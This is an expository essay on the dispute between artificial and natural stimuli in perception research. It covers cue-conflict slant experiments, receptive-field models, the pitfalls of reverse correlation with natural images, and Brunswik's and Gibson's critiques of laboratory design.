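# Natural and Artificial Stimuli in the Study of Perception, and What Cue-Conflict Tests Can Show

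## What the dispute is about

In experiments on perception, researchers present something to the senses and record what an observer reports or how neurons respond. They have long disagreed about what to present. Some favour simple displays that they can specify completely, such as a striped patch or a field of random dots. Others favour scenes and sounds from outside the laboratory, because the senses evolved to handle those. They disagree most sharply about displays in which the experimenter makes two sources of information that normally agree conflict, to measure how much each one influences perception.

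Hillis, Watt and colleagues (2004) used displays of this kind in *Slant from texture and disparity cues*. Their observers looked into mirrors that sent a separate computer image to each eye. They saw a flat patch covered in irregular polygons and turned about a vertical axis, like a partly open door. Texture and binocular disparity both indicated how far the patch had turned. The texture cue was that the polygons looked smaller and narrower towards the far side. Binocular disparity is the small difference between the two eyes' views. On some trials texture indicated a slant of 30 degrees and disparity indicated 35, where 0 degrees means a surface that faces the observer squarely.

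To build such a display, Hillis and colleagues first worked out how a patterned surface at 30 degrees would look from a point midway between the eyes. They then traced the lines of sight from that point onto a second, virtual surface at 35 degrees and marked where each line landed. Finally, they projected those marks to the left and right eyes. A real surface could produce nearly the same pair of images, but only if someone had painted it with polygons distorted in exactly the right way.

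On each trial, the observer saw this surface and another on which texture and disparity agreed, and judged which slanted more. Hillis and colleagues varied the slant of the consistent surface from trial to trial to find where the two looked equal. Suppose the match came at 33 degrees. Perceived slant would then have moved three of the five degrees from the texture value towards the disparity value, so disparity would have 60 percent of the influence. The observer would probably not have noticed the conflict. In earlier work with similar displays, people generally failed to detect even a 10-degree conflict.

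The texture and disparity of a real door come from the same piece of wood, so they should not differ by five degrees. Applying the laboratory result of 33 to ordinary seeing therefore requires two assumptions, either of which could be false even if the other is true. The first is that vision treats a bare patch of polygons as it treats a door in a hallway. The second is that vision combines texture and disparity in the same way when they disagree as when they agree.

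### The terms

A stimulus is whatever the experimenter presents, such as a flash, a tone or a photograph. An artificial stimulus is a display built from a few controlled parameters. The standard example in vision is the Gabor patch, a set of blurred stripes that fades out at the edges. The experimenter chooses the orientation, width and contrast of the stripes, the size and position of the patch, and little else. A natural stimulus is a real scene, object or sound, or a recording that preserves its ordinary statistics, such as a photograph of zebras.

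Natural and artificial stimuli differ in how much varies besides the property under study. A hundred Gabor displays that signal the same depth will look much alike, while a hundred patches of real scenes at that depth will include bark, gravel, cloth and skin. *Linking normative models of natural tasks to descriptive models of neural response* treats this irrelevant variation as the important difference between estimating depth or speed from natural images and estimating them from the usual laboratory stimuli.

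A naturalistic stimulus falls between the two. It is a controlled stimulus that keeps chosen properties of natural ones. For example, at a 2016 Vision Sciences Society symposium organised by Scarfe (2016, *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*), David Brainard, who studies how people perceive the colours of objects, described scenes rendered with physically accurate computer graphics. In such a scene an experimenter can change the lighting without changing any of the objects, which is hard to do cleanly in a real room. Many researchers, including Victor (2026) in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, use "naturalistic" more loosely and also apply it to images of real scenes.

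Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, argue that artificial versus natural and simple versus complex are separate scales, and that how complex a stimulus is depends on who is looking. A Gabor patch is simple for a researcher who has an equation for it. A volunteer in a brain scanner may see a blurry disc with zebra-like stripes and not know what to make of it, whereas a photograph of zebras needs no explanation.

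A cue is one source of information about a property of the world. Texture and disparity, for example, are both cues to slant. In a cue conflict, two cues signal different values of the same property, as in the display where one cue signals a slant of 30 degrees and the other signals 35. Cues from different senses can also conflict, for instance when a voice comes from one side of a room and the moving lips are on the other.

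In single-neuron experiments, the receptive field describes which properties of an image change the neuron's response. Carandini, Demb and colleagues, in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, give the common formal version, a set of weights, one for each point of the image. To predict how strongly the neuron fires, one multiplies the light at each point by its weight and adds up the products. If the positive weights form an upright strip with negative weights on both sides, a bright vertical bar makes the neuron fire strongly and a horizontal one hardly affects it.

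"Ecological validity" causes the most confusion of any term in this dispute because it has two meanings. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined it for the correlation between a cue and the property it signals. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of an observer judging another person's age. If grey hair correlates closely with age among the people the observer meets, it has high ecological validity as a cue to age. If everyone starts dyeing their hair, its validity falls. In this sense, ecological validity is a property of an environment rather than of an experiment.

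The phrase is now applied to experiments, and a result has ecological validity if it holds in everyday conditions. Clinicians who test patients after a brain injury worry about this, since a good score on an abstract test may not predict whether the patient can cook a meal or shop for food. Holleman and colleagues complain that researchers routinely dismiss a study as ecologically invalid without defining the term or saying how they judged it. Texture and disparity in the slant display have high ecological validity in Brunswik's sense, because both are good guides to the slant of real surfaces. A critic could still call the experiment ecologically invalid in the current sense.

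### Two questions in one

Much of the argument over "unnatural" stimuli runs two complaints together.

Some critics doubt that simple stimuli reveal how a system handles complex ones. Whether they do depends largely on whether responses add up. If a neuron's response to two patterns shown together equals the sum of its responses to each alone, then its responses to a complete set of simple patterns are enough to predict its response to any image. Victor starts from this case because it makes artificial stimuli so attractive. But a neuron that departs strongly from addition may respond to a combination in a way that its responses to the parts do not predict. Everyone agrees that real neurons depart from addition to some degree, but they disagree about how much, and about whether more experiments with simple stimuli can identify the departures.

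The other complaint is specific to cue conflicts. Making two cues disagree might change the processing that the experimenter wants to measure. An observer who averages texture and disparity when they nearly match might ignore one of them when they differ greatly. Knill and Saunders (2003), in *Do humans optimally integrate stereo and texture information*, designed their experiment to avoid this problem. They needed displays in which only disparity indicated slant, and they considered scattering dots so evenly across the image that the texture would always indicate a surface facing the observer. They rejected this option because, at most of the slants they tested, it would have created "a large, unnatural cue conflict", and observers might have responded with some unknown strategy. Yet they measured cue weights with small conflicts, as Hillis and colleagues did a year later. There is therefore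 an intermediate position, that whether the measurement is sound depends on the size of the conflict.

Either complaint can apply without the other. A single grating on a screen is highly artificial, but an experimenter who uses it to map a receptive field need not set any cues against each other, so it raises only the doubt about generalisation. A film of a real face dubbed with the wrong syllable raises only the doubt about conflicting cues, because the face and voice are both recordings of natural events and only their pairing is artificial. The slanted patch of polygons is open to both doubts, which is one reason it makes a good test case.

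Evidence on one question therefore settles little about the other. If a model fitted to gratings predicted a neuron's response to every frame of a nature film, that would be strong support for using artificial stimuli, but it would not show whether a five-degree conflict disturbs the way people judge slant. Similarly, if someone showed that small conflicts are harmless for patches of polygons, a sceptic could accept this and still doubt that the measured weights apply to a grassy bank.

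The confusion between plain and conflicting stimuli is understandable, because Brunswik's criticism of laboratory practice covered both. *Keep it real* recounts how he attacked the practice of reducing the world to a few hand-picked variables, partly because it tends to impose relationships among variables that do not occur in nature. A cue conflict is such a relationship. "Ecological validity", his term for the validity of a cue, has since become a general term for criticizing experiments, whether their stimuli are plain or conflicting. *Multisensory integration, perception and ecological validity* (De Gelder and Bertelson, 2003), for instance, raised ecological validity in a field where the typical experiment gives two senses incongruent information about the same source.

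### How the debate developed

Complaints about unnatural experiments are older than any of these techniques. At the end of the nineteenth century, Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch, and timed their escapes. His critic Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills called the situations unnatural but never explained what made them unfit.

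Bars and gratings became the dominant stimuli in vision research during the 1960s. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described neurons in the visual cortex that prefer edges and bars of a particular orientation (1962), and Christina Enroth-Cugell and John Robson used gratings to characterise neurons in the retina (1966). These stimuli suited the mathematics of the receptive field so well that the weighted sum served as the standard model of a neuron's response until the 1990s. By then experimenters had found many responses that it could not explain. In November 2005 Carandini and colleagues, including Yang Dan and Nicole Rust, asked how well the revised models predicted responses to stimuli like those found in nature. The next month Dan and Rust took opposite sides in a pair of essays in *Nature Neuroscience*. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argued that natural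 stimuli are vital to further progress. Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, argued that researchers should build their models with artificial stimuli and test them with natural ones. Both pairs wanted to explain how the visual system handles natural scenes.

The argument soon spread beyond vision. In June 2006, de Gelder convened a symposium to start a similar debate about how the senses work together (*Models of multisensory integration*, 2006). Many audiovisual experiments paired simple synthetic stimuli, and researchers tacitly assumed that the resulting models would apply equally well to naturalistic combinations. One of the symposium's questions was whether the binding of signals from different senses depends on whether the stimuli are synthetic or naturalistic.

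Ten years later, Scarfe's symposium had six speakers, whose positions were more like a range than two camps. J. Anthony Movshon again defended synthetic stimuli. Brainard argued for computer simulation as an intermediate choice, and Johannes Burge for natural images analysed with the rigour usually associated with artificial ones. Jenny Read, who studies depth vision in the praying mantis, described a practical compromise. She needed displays that were natural enough for a mantis to strike at but artificial enough for her to interpret the strike.

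The dispute returned twice in 2026. In May, *What makes a task naturalistic?* (Fooken and Rothkopf, 2026) shifted attention from what observers see to what they are doing, with talks on walking over rough ground and playing video games in a brain scanner. In September, the choice between naturalistic and artificial stimuli was a main theme of a special issue of the *Journal of Vision*, where Victor called it perhaps the most "persistently and passionately debated" aspect of experimental design. He argues that the gap between the two kinds of stimulus looks wider than it is because the mathematical description of natural images is still so incomplete.

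## The case for artificial stimuli

Rust and Movshon thought two beliefs were behind the new fashion for natural images. The first was that forty years of recording had failed to capture important aspects of the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had just estimated that as much as 85 percent of V1's function was unexplained. The second belief was that simplistic artificial stimuli had caused this failure. Rust and Movshon rejected both beliefs, for reasons that depend on what models of V1 neurons included by 2005.

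### The old and new standard models

The old standard model, dated to about 1985, takes a weighted sum of the image, using the receptive field's weights as a linear filter. One filter is enough for the neurons that Hubel and Wiesel called simple cells. Because a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes, a threshold then sets every negative sum to zero. The result is an average firing rate, and the model generates individual spikes at random around that average.

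Complex cells respond to a bar of the right orientation anywhere in the receptive field, whether the bar is light or dark. A single filter cannot do this, because its output for a dark bar is the negative of its output for a light one. The model therefore uses two filters with the same orientation, one shifted a quarter of a cycle from the other. It squares both outputs and adds them. Squaring removes the difference between light and dark. As a grating drifts past, the two outputs rise and fall like a sine and a cosine, and because sin² + cos² = 1, the sum of their squares stays constant.

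This model did reasonably well with checkerboards, random-dot textures and even some photographs, but it also failed in several ways. It needed additional filters to describe some neurons. Others fired more regularly than random timing would produce, which matters for predictions over less than about 50 milliseconds. Responses also depend on recent stimuli, an effect called contrast adaptation. Rust and Movshon call the model with these problems repaired the "new standard model".

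The remaining repairs concern context. Gain controls adjust how strongly a neuron responds according to the average light level, the local contrast and the timing of the stimulus. Carandini and colleagues describe how raising the contrast makes a retinal neuron's filter weaker and faster, so a filter measured at one contrast gives poor predictions at another. In V1, a grating at right angles to a neuron's preferred orientation adds almost nothing to the weighted sum, yet it reduces the response when laid over a grating at the preferred orientation. David Heeger's normalization model explains this by dividing the neuron's squared output by the sum of its neighbours' activity and a constant that keeps the divisor above zero. If the squared output is 9, the neighbours' activity is 2 and the constant is 1, the response is 9/(1 + 2) = 3. If the second grating raises the neighbours' activity to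 8, the response falls to 9/(1 + 8) = 1. Surround suppression is a similar reduction caused by patterns outside the receptive field, which produce no response on their own.

Experimenters discovered all of these mechanisms using synthetic stimuli such as bars and gratings, not natural ones. Rust and Movshon add that nobody had shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the new model could not capture.

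The first of these claims is weaker than it sounds, because for most of those forty years hardly anyone was looking with natural stimuli. The second is true partly because nobody could run the test. Rust and Movshon acknowledge that no available method could measure every component of the new model in a single cell, so nobody could fit the model to a cell and show that it failed to predict that cell's responses. But this limitation also weakens the case against artificial stimuli. When a model without gain control or surround suppression predicts responses to a film badly, the missing parts may be the whole explanation, so we need not suppose that natural images engage an unknown mechanism.

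### How correlated images hide the cause of a spike

A common way to find a neuron's filter is to show it a long random sequence of images and average the ones that came just before a spike. The result is called the spike-triggered average, and the general technique is called reverse correlation. It works well with white noise, in which every pixel varies independently. A pixel that has no effect on the neuron is bright before some spikes and dark before others, so it averages out to grey. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so a pixel with no effect can still show up in the average if a neighbouring pixel affects the neuron.

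The problem appears even in images with only two pixels, A and B. Suppose an experimenter shows four such images equally often. The table gives each pixel's brightness relative to the average grey, and the correlation between A and B across the four images is exactly 0.9. Two neurons respond only to A. The linear neuron fires 2 + A spikes. The neuron with a threshold fires A spikes, or none when A is negative.

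| Image | Pixel A | Pixel B | Spikes, linear neuron | Spikes, neuron with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The linear neuron fires eight spikes. The average value of A over those spikes is 1.25, and the average value of B is 1.125. An experimenter who trusted these averages would conclude that the neuron responds to both pixels almost equally.

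For this neuron, the correlation is easy to correct for. A and B vary by the same amount, so if B had no effect, its average should be 0.9 times A's, or 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125. The experimenter found exactly this value, so subtracting it leaves zero for B. The same subtraction for A leaves 1.25 − 0.9 × 1.125, or about 0.24. The corrected values therefore correctly attribute the neuron's response to A alone. With more pixels, the equivalent step is to multiply the spike-triggered average by the inverse of the covariance matrix, the table of how strongly each pixel varies with every other.

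The same correction gives the wrong result for the neuron with a threshold. Over its three spikes, A averages 1.67 and B averages 1.33. The correction subtracts 0.9 × 1.67 = 1.5 from B's average, leaving −0.17, and 0.9 × 1.33 = 1.2 from A's, leaving 0.47. Pixel B now seems to inhibit the neuron, with a little over a third of A's strength, although it has no effect. This happens because B follows A closely across the whole set of two bright and two dark images, but the neuron fires only to the bright pair, in which B is lower when A is higher.

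This error requires both a threshold and brightnesses that don't follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. If the brightnesses were Gaussian, B would average 0.9 times A at every level of A, and the correction would work for both neurons. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek derived the general rule in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*. Dividing out the correlation recovers the filter of a linear neuron whatever the stimuli, and that of a nonlinear neuron with a single filter if the stimuli are Gaussian. It can fail for a nonlinear neuron when the stimuli are not Gaussian, and photographs are far from Gaussian. In a simulation, they gave one model neuron patches of photographs and Gaussian noise with the same pairwise correlations. The correction recovered the true filter from the noise and a distorted one from the photographs.

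The error can occur even when the stimulus has no correlations. In *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*, Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008) simulated a neuron that multiplied two successive light levels by 0.3 and −0.15, added the results and passed the sum through a threshold. They drew each light level independently from a lopsided distribution with many dim values and a few very bright ones, as in natural scenes. The spike-triggered average was wrong, and correcting for correlation had no effect because there was none to divide out.

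Noise in real recordings creates a further difficulty. In the two-pixel example, only images 1 and 2 can separate A from B, because the pixels are identical in the other two. Across the set, the sum of A and B has 19 times the variance of their difference. The correction has to magnify that small difference, which also magnifies any noise in the spike counts. Lesica and colleagues warn that noise can dominate the estimate when there are hundreds of pixels and strong correlations.

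These problems have partial solutions. Rust worked with Sharpee and colleagues on one that replaces the average with a search for the filter whose output carries the most information about when spikes occur. They tested it on a simulated auditory neuron using recordings of English and Russian prose. The spike-triggered averages from the two languages differed from each other and from the true filter, while the search found nearly the same correct filter from both. So the correlations in natural stimuli do not always prevent researchers from finding the correct filter, but the search still assumes that the neuron's response depends on only a few filters. Rust and Movshon argued in 2005 that some such assumption is unavoidable when the architecture of a system is unknown.

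### Why natural images should test models

Rust and Movshon argue that spike-triggered methods are "not model-free", though many researchers regarded them as a way to let the data determine the model. Most of these methods fit a version of the old standard model, with one or more filters feeding a fixed nonlinearity and then a random spike generator. The spike-triggered average on its own requires even stronger assumptions. A complex cell fires equally to light and dark bars, so its average is nearly blank, and an experimenter who relied on it alone would conclude that the cell responds to nothing. Methods that look for several filters at once solve that problem but still leave out gain control and the surround. If they predict responses to natural scenes poorly, that is to be expected, because the model was already known to be incomplete.

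They make a related objection to theorists who start from natural scenes and ask which filters would represent them best. The answer depends on what "best" means. Some theorists look for a code in which few neurons are active at once, others for one in which the neurons' outputs are statistically independent. Both goals are reasonable, but nobody knows which, if either, the brain satisfies. Most of these calculations also produce filters like those in the old model of simple cells, without the later additions to that model.

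Rust and Movshon then suppose that someone has fitted the complete new model to a neuron and that it still fails on natural scenes. The failure would show that something was missing but would give little help in finding it. From one frame of a film to the next, the light level, the contrast, and the patterns in and around the receptive field can all change together. To find out whether the surround is responsible, an experimenter would want to hold the central pattern fixed and vary only what lies outside it, which requires a synthetic display. This is the best part of their case, because it would hold even if better statistics removed every problem with correlation. It is also why they reserve natural images for testing.

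### A model fitted to photographs

Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019) tested a similar argument in practice in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*. They used the TID database, which contains photographs damaged by compression, noise and other distortions, along with many people's ratings of their quality. Engineers use such databases to predict how visible a flaw will be. The databases also seem like a good source of data for a model of human vision, since they combine natural scenes with many human judgements.

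Their model processes an image in four stages. The last stage, which resembles V1, splits the image into bands, each containing detail of one size and orientation, and then applies divisive normalization. In the first version, Model A, the divisor included only activity from the same band. They set the parameters of this stage by fitting the model to a small part of the database. On the whole database, Model A predicted people's ratings better than SSIM, the standard measure of image quality.

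Martinez-Garcia and colleagues then ran Model A on simple striped patterns. One test pattern had coarse vertical stripes and the other had fine horizontal ones. They increased each pattern's contrast step by step on coarse and fine backgrounds of several contrasts and orientations. People find a pattern harder to see on a background that resembles it, an effect called masking, so a fine background should hide fine stripes more than a coarse background does. Model A handled the coarse test pattern correctly. With the fine one, however, the coarse background reduced the model's response as much as the fine background did, and anyone looking at the patterns can see that this is wrong.

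To repair the model, they built Model B, in which activity in one band could enter the divisor of another. This did not help at first, because most of the settings came from Model A. But each striped pattern mainly activates a single band, so they could see which settings to change. They reduced the influence of the coarse bands on the divisor and increased that of the fine ones. They also lowered the constant in the divisor, especially for the fine bands, since a large constant outweighs everything added to it. Such changes easily upset the balance between coarse and fine responses that the good predictions depended on, so they included a scaling term to preserve it. The adjusted model showed the right pattern of masking and predicted the ratings about as well as before.

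The adjustments were manual and were meant to get the direction of the effects right, not to match measured thresholds. Model A also had no connections between bands, so its failure may partly reflect its design. The two versions of Model B make a more informative comparison because they have the same structure. Their predictions of the ratings did not differ significantly, but only one version gets masking right, so the ratings could not be used to distinguish a faulty account of masking from a better one. According to Martinez-Garcia and colleagues, the database contains no examples that show how patterns of different sizes mask one another on different backgrounds, so the model could fit the data without getting this right.

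They report a similar problem with brightness. Perceived brightness is a strongly nonlinear function of light level, but the first stage of their model came out almost linear when they fitted it to the database. They suggest that the photographs covered too narrow a range of light levels to require a nonlinear response. Both problems come more from what the database left out than from its use of photographs, and they recommend fitting these parts of a model to other natural-image databases, with carefully controlled contrast or a wider range of light levels.

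### What the defenders concede

These advocates of artificial stimuli also see a role for natural ones. Rust and Movshon accept that natural images may be the best or even the only way to begin studying neurons with complex properties and unknown circuitry, such as those in higher visual areas. An experimenter who does not know what makes a neuron fire cannot design a useful grating for it. Rust and Movshon divide discovery into two phases, first exploring with whatever stimuli are effective and then testing specific hypotheses, and they place V1 firmly in the second. They also accept natural scenes as the final benchmark for any model. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues go further and recommend alternating between the two kinds of data while fitting a model, using natural images to set the main trends and artificial ones to correct the details.

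Even a benchmark made of photographs needs careful design. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) tested a simple V1-like model, which should have been poor at recognising objects, on a standard set of supposedly natural images. It outperformed the best recognition systems of the time. In response, they designed a test that looked simpler but covered more of the variation found in the real world.

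## The case for natural stimuli

Rust and Movshon would use natural scenes to test a model that researchers had already built with artificial stimuli. Felsen and Dan wanted to use them much earlier. They argued that to explain how neural circuits process the natural environment, researchers must know both what natural stimuli are like and how neurons respond to them.

### When responses do not add up

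An invented example shows what can happen when responses do not add. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the image, as in the old standard model, and then squares that sum. Grating A gives a sum of 3 and grating B a sum of 2. Shifting B by half a cycle, which swaps its light and dark stripes, changes its sum to −2.

| Display | Weighted sum | Response (sum squared) |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3 | 9 |
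| B alone | 2 | 4 |
| A and B together | 5 | 25 |
| Shifted B alone | −2 | 4 |
| A and shifted B together | 1 | 1 |

The responses to gratings A and B alone add up to 13, but the two together produce a response of 25. When B is shifted, the pair produces a response of only 1, even though the shift does not change the response to B alone. An experimenter who had tested only single gratings could not have predicted either result, because the response to the pair depends on how the two sets of stripes line up.

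Real neurons can behave just as unexpectedly. Olshausen's *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* includes a recording by James Knierim and David Van Essen from a V1 cell that fired slightly more when a texture appeared only outside its receptive field. Putting that texture around a pattern inside the receptive field lowered the cell's response by about 42 percent, although it should have raised the response if responses added. Across 122 cells, the average reduction was 34 percent.

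An experimenter can test combinations, as Knierim and Van Essen did, but their number grows quickly. A hundred gratings make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Olshausen calculated that even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has more than 10<sup>100</sup> possible versions. Nobody can show them all, so experimenters have to choose which to show, and Olshausen recommended natural scenes.

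He multiplied two fractions to estimate that about 85 percent of V1's function was not understood. He judged that experimenters had adequately sampled only about 40 percent of V1 neurons, because electrodes tend to miss cells that rarely fire. He also judged that models could explain 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the recorded cells' responses. With the middle of that range, the product is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, which leaves about 86 percent not understood.

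Most of that gap has little to do with the choice of stimulus. Sixty of the 86 points come from neurons that experimenters had not properly sampled, so even a perfect model of the recorded cells would not remove them. The calculation also counts unsampled neurons as completely unexplained, although they might behave just like their neighbours.

Later evidence suggests that many visual neurons do not follow the textbook model. The Allen Brain Observatory, a large survey of the visual cortex of mice, recorded many neurons at once, including some with subtle responses. According to Lab Manager's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds*, fewer than 10 percent of 60,000 neurons followed the model. About two thirds of the rest responded reliably but in more specialised ways than the model predicts, and the others did not respond reliably to anything in the experiment.

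Nonlinearity is therefore a good reason to distrust predictions from single gratings, but a weaker reason to prefer photographs. Knierim and Van Essen found their effect with synthetic textures, and Rust and Movshon could reply that researchers had also found the other known nonlinearities with artificial stimuli. Advocates of natural images need a further argument to show that these images are special.

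### Vision adapted to natural scenes

Yuille and Kersten (2006), in *Vision as Bayesian inference*, base the argument for natural stimuli on the task that vision performs. They treat seeing as working out which objects produced an image, when different objects can produce similar images. This gets harder as the variety of possible objects grows. If a display can contain only whole letters, a shape that looks like a B must be one, but if it can also contain bars and fragments of letters, the same shape might be a B behind a bar or fragments that happen to line up with a bar. An experiment that uses only whole letters therefore can't test how vision resolves this ambiguity.

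Yuille and Kersten compare testing vision with artificial stimuli to judging a soldier by his skill with a water pistol. Their example from computer vision is the random-dot stereogram, a pair of dot patterns that are identical except that one region is shifted sideways in one of them. A person who views one pattern with each eye sees that region at a different depth from the rest. To recover the depth, a program has to match the dots in one pattern to those in the other. Many programs do this well with dots but give "terrible results" with natural images.

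The failure of those programs shows that a theory can completely explain performance with dots and still be wrong about ordinary seeing. It does not show that human vision handles dots and natural scenes differently, because people, unlike the programs, see depth in both. Researchers also learned from stereograms that people can see depth from disparity without first recognising an object, which would have been hard to show with photographs. Yuille and Kersten themselves accept artificial stimuli as a worthwhile starting point.

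In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) provided direct evidence for adaptation to natural scenes. They measured how sensitive V1 neurons were to particular visual features in natural images and in random stimuli. Complex cells, but not simple cells, were markedly more sensitive to the features in natural images.

Felsen and colleagues also found that the increased sensitivity was due to the regular phases of natural images rather than their power spectrum. Any image is a sum of gratings. The power spectrum describes how strong each grating is, and the phases describe where its stripes fall. In a photograph of a branch, many gratings line up along the edge of the branch, and scrambling their phases would turn that edge into a cloudy texture.

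This result supports a moderate version of the argument. Mante, Bonin and Carandini (2008) cite Felsen and Dan for the stronger suggestion that natural and artificial stimuli may engage entirely different mechanisms. Higher sensitivity in one class of cells does not establish that, because it could come from a single mechanism whose response depends on how the parts of an image line up, as the invented neuron's does.

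### Brunswik's representative design

Brunswik had criticised laboratory displays decades earlier on statistical grounds. Psychologists test many people because a result from one person may not hold for others, but they are much less careful about generalising from a few displays to everything else people see. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe Brunswik's criticism of this "double standard". Under his alternative, representative design, the experimenter decides which situations the conclusion should cover and then samples from them, as one would sample people.

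Brunswik tried this in 1944 with a study of how well people judge size. For four weeks an experimenter periodically followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. In each of 180 situations, the experimenter then measured the object, its distance and the size of its image at the eye. Size and distance varied together as they normally did in her life, and Brunswik proposed to separate their influences afterwards with statistics such as partial correlation.

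Brunswik's *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956) describes several ways in which ordinary experiments disturb the relations between variables. Some experiments make variables change together. If two lines are at the same distance, for example, the longer line also casts the longer image on the retina, so the experimenter cannot tell from the results which of the two lengths the observer judged. Other experiments separate variables that normally go together, as factorial designs do by pairing every value of one variable with every value of another equally often.

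Suppose an experimenter pairs texture slants of 20, 30 and 40 degrees with disparity slants of the same three values, in every combination. The two slants differ in six of the nine displays, and their correlation across the set is zero, whereas for real surfaces it is close to 1.

This mattered to Brunswik because he thought that no cue is perfectly dependable, so people learn how well each one predicts what they want to know and which cues tend to occur together. If one is missing or doubtful, they use another. Someone who suspects that a stranger dyes his hair can judge the stranger's age from his skin. If an experiment removes the correlations that make such substitutions useful, observers may adopt a strategy they do not use elsewhere.

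A cue-conflict display is the clearest case of what Brunswik opposed. A plain patch of polygons leaves out most of what a real scene contains, but its texture and disparity can still agree, as they would on a real surface. In a conflict display, the experimenter breaks the correlation that allows one cue to stand in for the other. A series of large conflicts could also show improbable stimuli too often and include stimuli that do not occur in the environment at all. Dhami and colleagues report that Brunswik warned experimenters against both practices.

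But Brunswik did not object to every separation of variables. If an experimenter places one line six times as far away as another of equal length, their retinal images differ greatly in size. Brunswik called this a step towards representativeness, because physical size and retinal size are only loosely related in everyday life. By the same reasoning, separating texture from disparity makes an experiment less representative, though smaller conflicts do so to a lesser degree. If the experimenter in the earlier example instead set disparity five degrees above or below each texture slant, equally often, the correlation between the two would be about 0.85 instead of zero.

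Evidence that broken correlations change people's behaviour is easier to find in research on decisions than in research on perception. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, a paper on descriptions of medical cases, cites a comparison by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, who found that people used different decision strategies for representative cases than for systematically varied ones. Brunswik's argument gives reason to suspect that observers do something similar when they judge slant, but it does not show that they do.

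### Gibson's objection to pictures

The psychologist James Gibson shared Brunswik's dislike of laboratory situations that were, in words that Dhami and colleagues quote, "convenient for the experimenter but atypical for the individual". But he objected to photographs as well as gratings, because he thought that animals perceive as they move around and act, and someone looking at a still picture can't do much of either.

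If you look with one eye and don't move, a door standing ajar can cast exactly the same image as a tapered board that faces you squarely, so your brain seems to need some rule for choosing between them. If you step to the side, the two images change differently. Gibson held that experimenters who fix the observer's head and show a still picture create the ambiguity that they then try to explain. Some later critics go further and deny that a moving observer ever meets a true cue conflict.

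Gibson also argued that people perceive what their surroundings allow them to do, such as walk on a firm, smooth surface. He called these possibilities affordances. A picture of a path shows such a surface, but nobody can walk on it.

Gibson's demands therefore differ considerably from those of Felsen and Dan. A nature film shown to an anaesthetised cat preserves many of the statistics of natural images, but the cat cannot explore the scene or act on it.

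### From natural images to natural situations

Much recent work is closer to Gibson's position. In *Ecological brain*, Vigliocco, Convertino and colleagues (2024) criticise the use of simple, static stimuli and of tasks unlike anything people do in daily life. They suggest that researchers take their instruments outside, as in a study that recorded brain activity while people walked around Queen Square in London, or bring more of the world into the laboratory, for instance by showing full-length films to people in scanners. They want researchers to alternate between the two, so that observations outside suggest hypotheses for controlled tests.

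Advocates of natural stimuli cite evidence that lifelike stimuli improve memory and object recognition and hold attention better. This is a good practical reason to use them, especially to study effects that are otherwise hard to detect. It is weaker evidence that experiments with pictures give misleading results, because lifelike stimuli may produce a stronger response through the same process that pictures do.

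Kaufhold, Borzello and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Lab*, extend the argument to the animals being studied. They argue that putting a domesticated rat in a natural setting isn't enough to make an experiment ecologically valid, because a rat raised in a laboratory may attend to different things there than a wild rat would. Wild orangutans, for example, explore new objects much less than zoo orangutans do. The same reasoning would apply to a laboratory cat watching a film of a forest.

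Kaufhold and colleagues also report evidence against distrusting laboratory animals in general. Fruit flies from laboratory and wild populations show no systematic differences in stress tolerance, body size or life history. The researchers also don't think natural settings always reveal the most, and they cite Josep Call, who studies animal cognition, for the argument that unfamiliar settings can uncover abilities that an animal's usual environment hides.

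### What counts as natural?

Critics have long complained that advocates of natural stimuli do not define "natural". For example, Olshausen and his colleagues tested models of V1 by showing anaesthetised cats "natural movies", including *The Big Lebowski*. The film contains real surfaces, shadows and moving people, so many of its image statistics may be natural. But a director chose the camera angles and an editor made the cuts, so the film differs from what a cat sees while hunting.

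Representative design has a more precise version of this problem. A sample can represent a population only if the researcher has defined the population, and Brunswik conceded that he had not done so precisely for his study of size. His 180 situations came from the life of one student, and a farmer or a sailor would have supplied different objects and distances. Even within her life, the sample depended on what happened to catch her attention.

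The term "ecological validity" has made such gaps easier to overlook. Vigliocco and colleagues trace its current meaning to the psychologist Martin Orne. Researchers now apply it to stimuli, tasks, settings, data and even theories. *Mapping ecological paradigms in educational psychology*, a 2026 review, found that ten studies, 14.1 percent of its sample, still used "ecological" mainly to mean relevant to the real world, without committing to an ecological theory.

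Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers name the context they want to explain instead of appealing to the "real world". They would replace "real-world attention" with, for example, attention while baking a cake or sitting in a waiting room. Researchers studying slant might specify indoor surfaces within reach, viewed with both eyes by someone who is free to move. An experimenter could then say exactly what a patch of polygons leaves out, and a critic would have to explain why the omission matters.

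Vigliocco and colleagues quote the psychologist John Kihlstrom's warning that even an experiment with extremely lifelike materials can lack ecological validity if it puts demands on people that the original situation does not. For example, a person who watches a film in a brain scanner has to lie still, cannot choose where to go and knows that researchers are watching. Walking through a real square avoids some of these demands, but the weather, the traffic and the people nearby all change at once.

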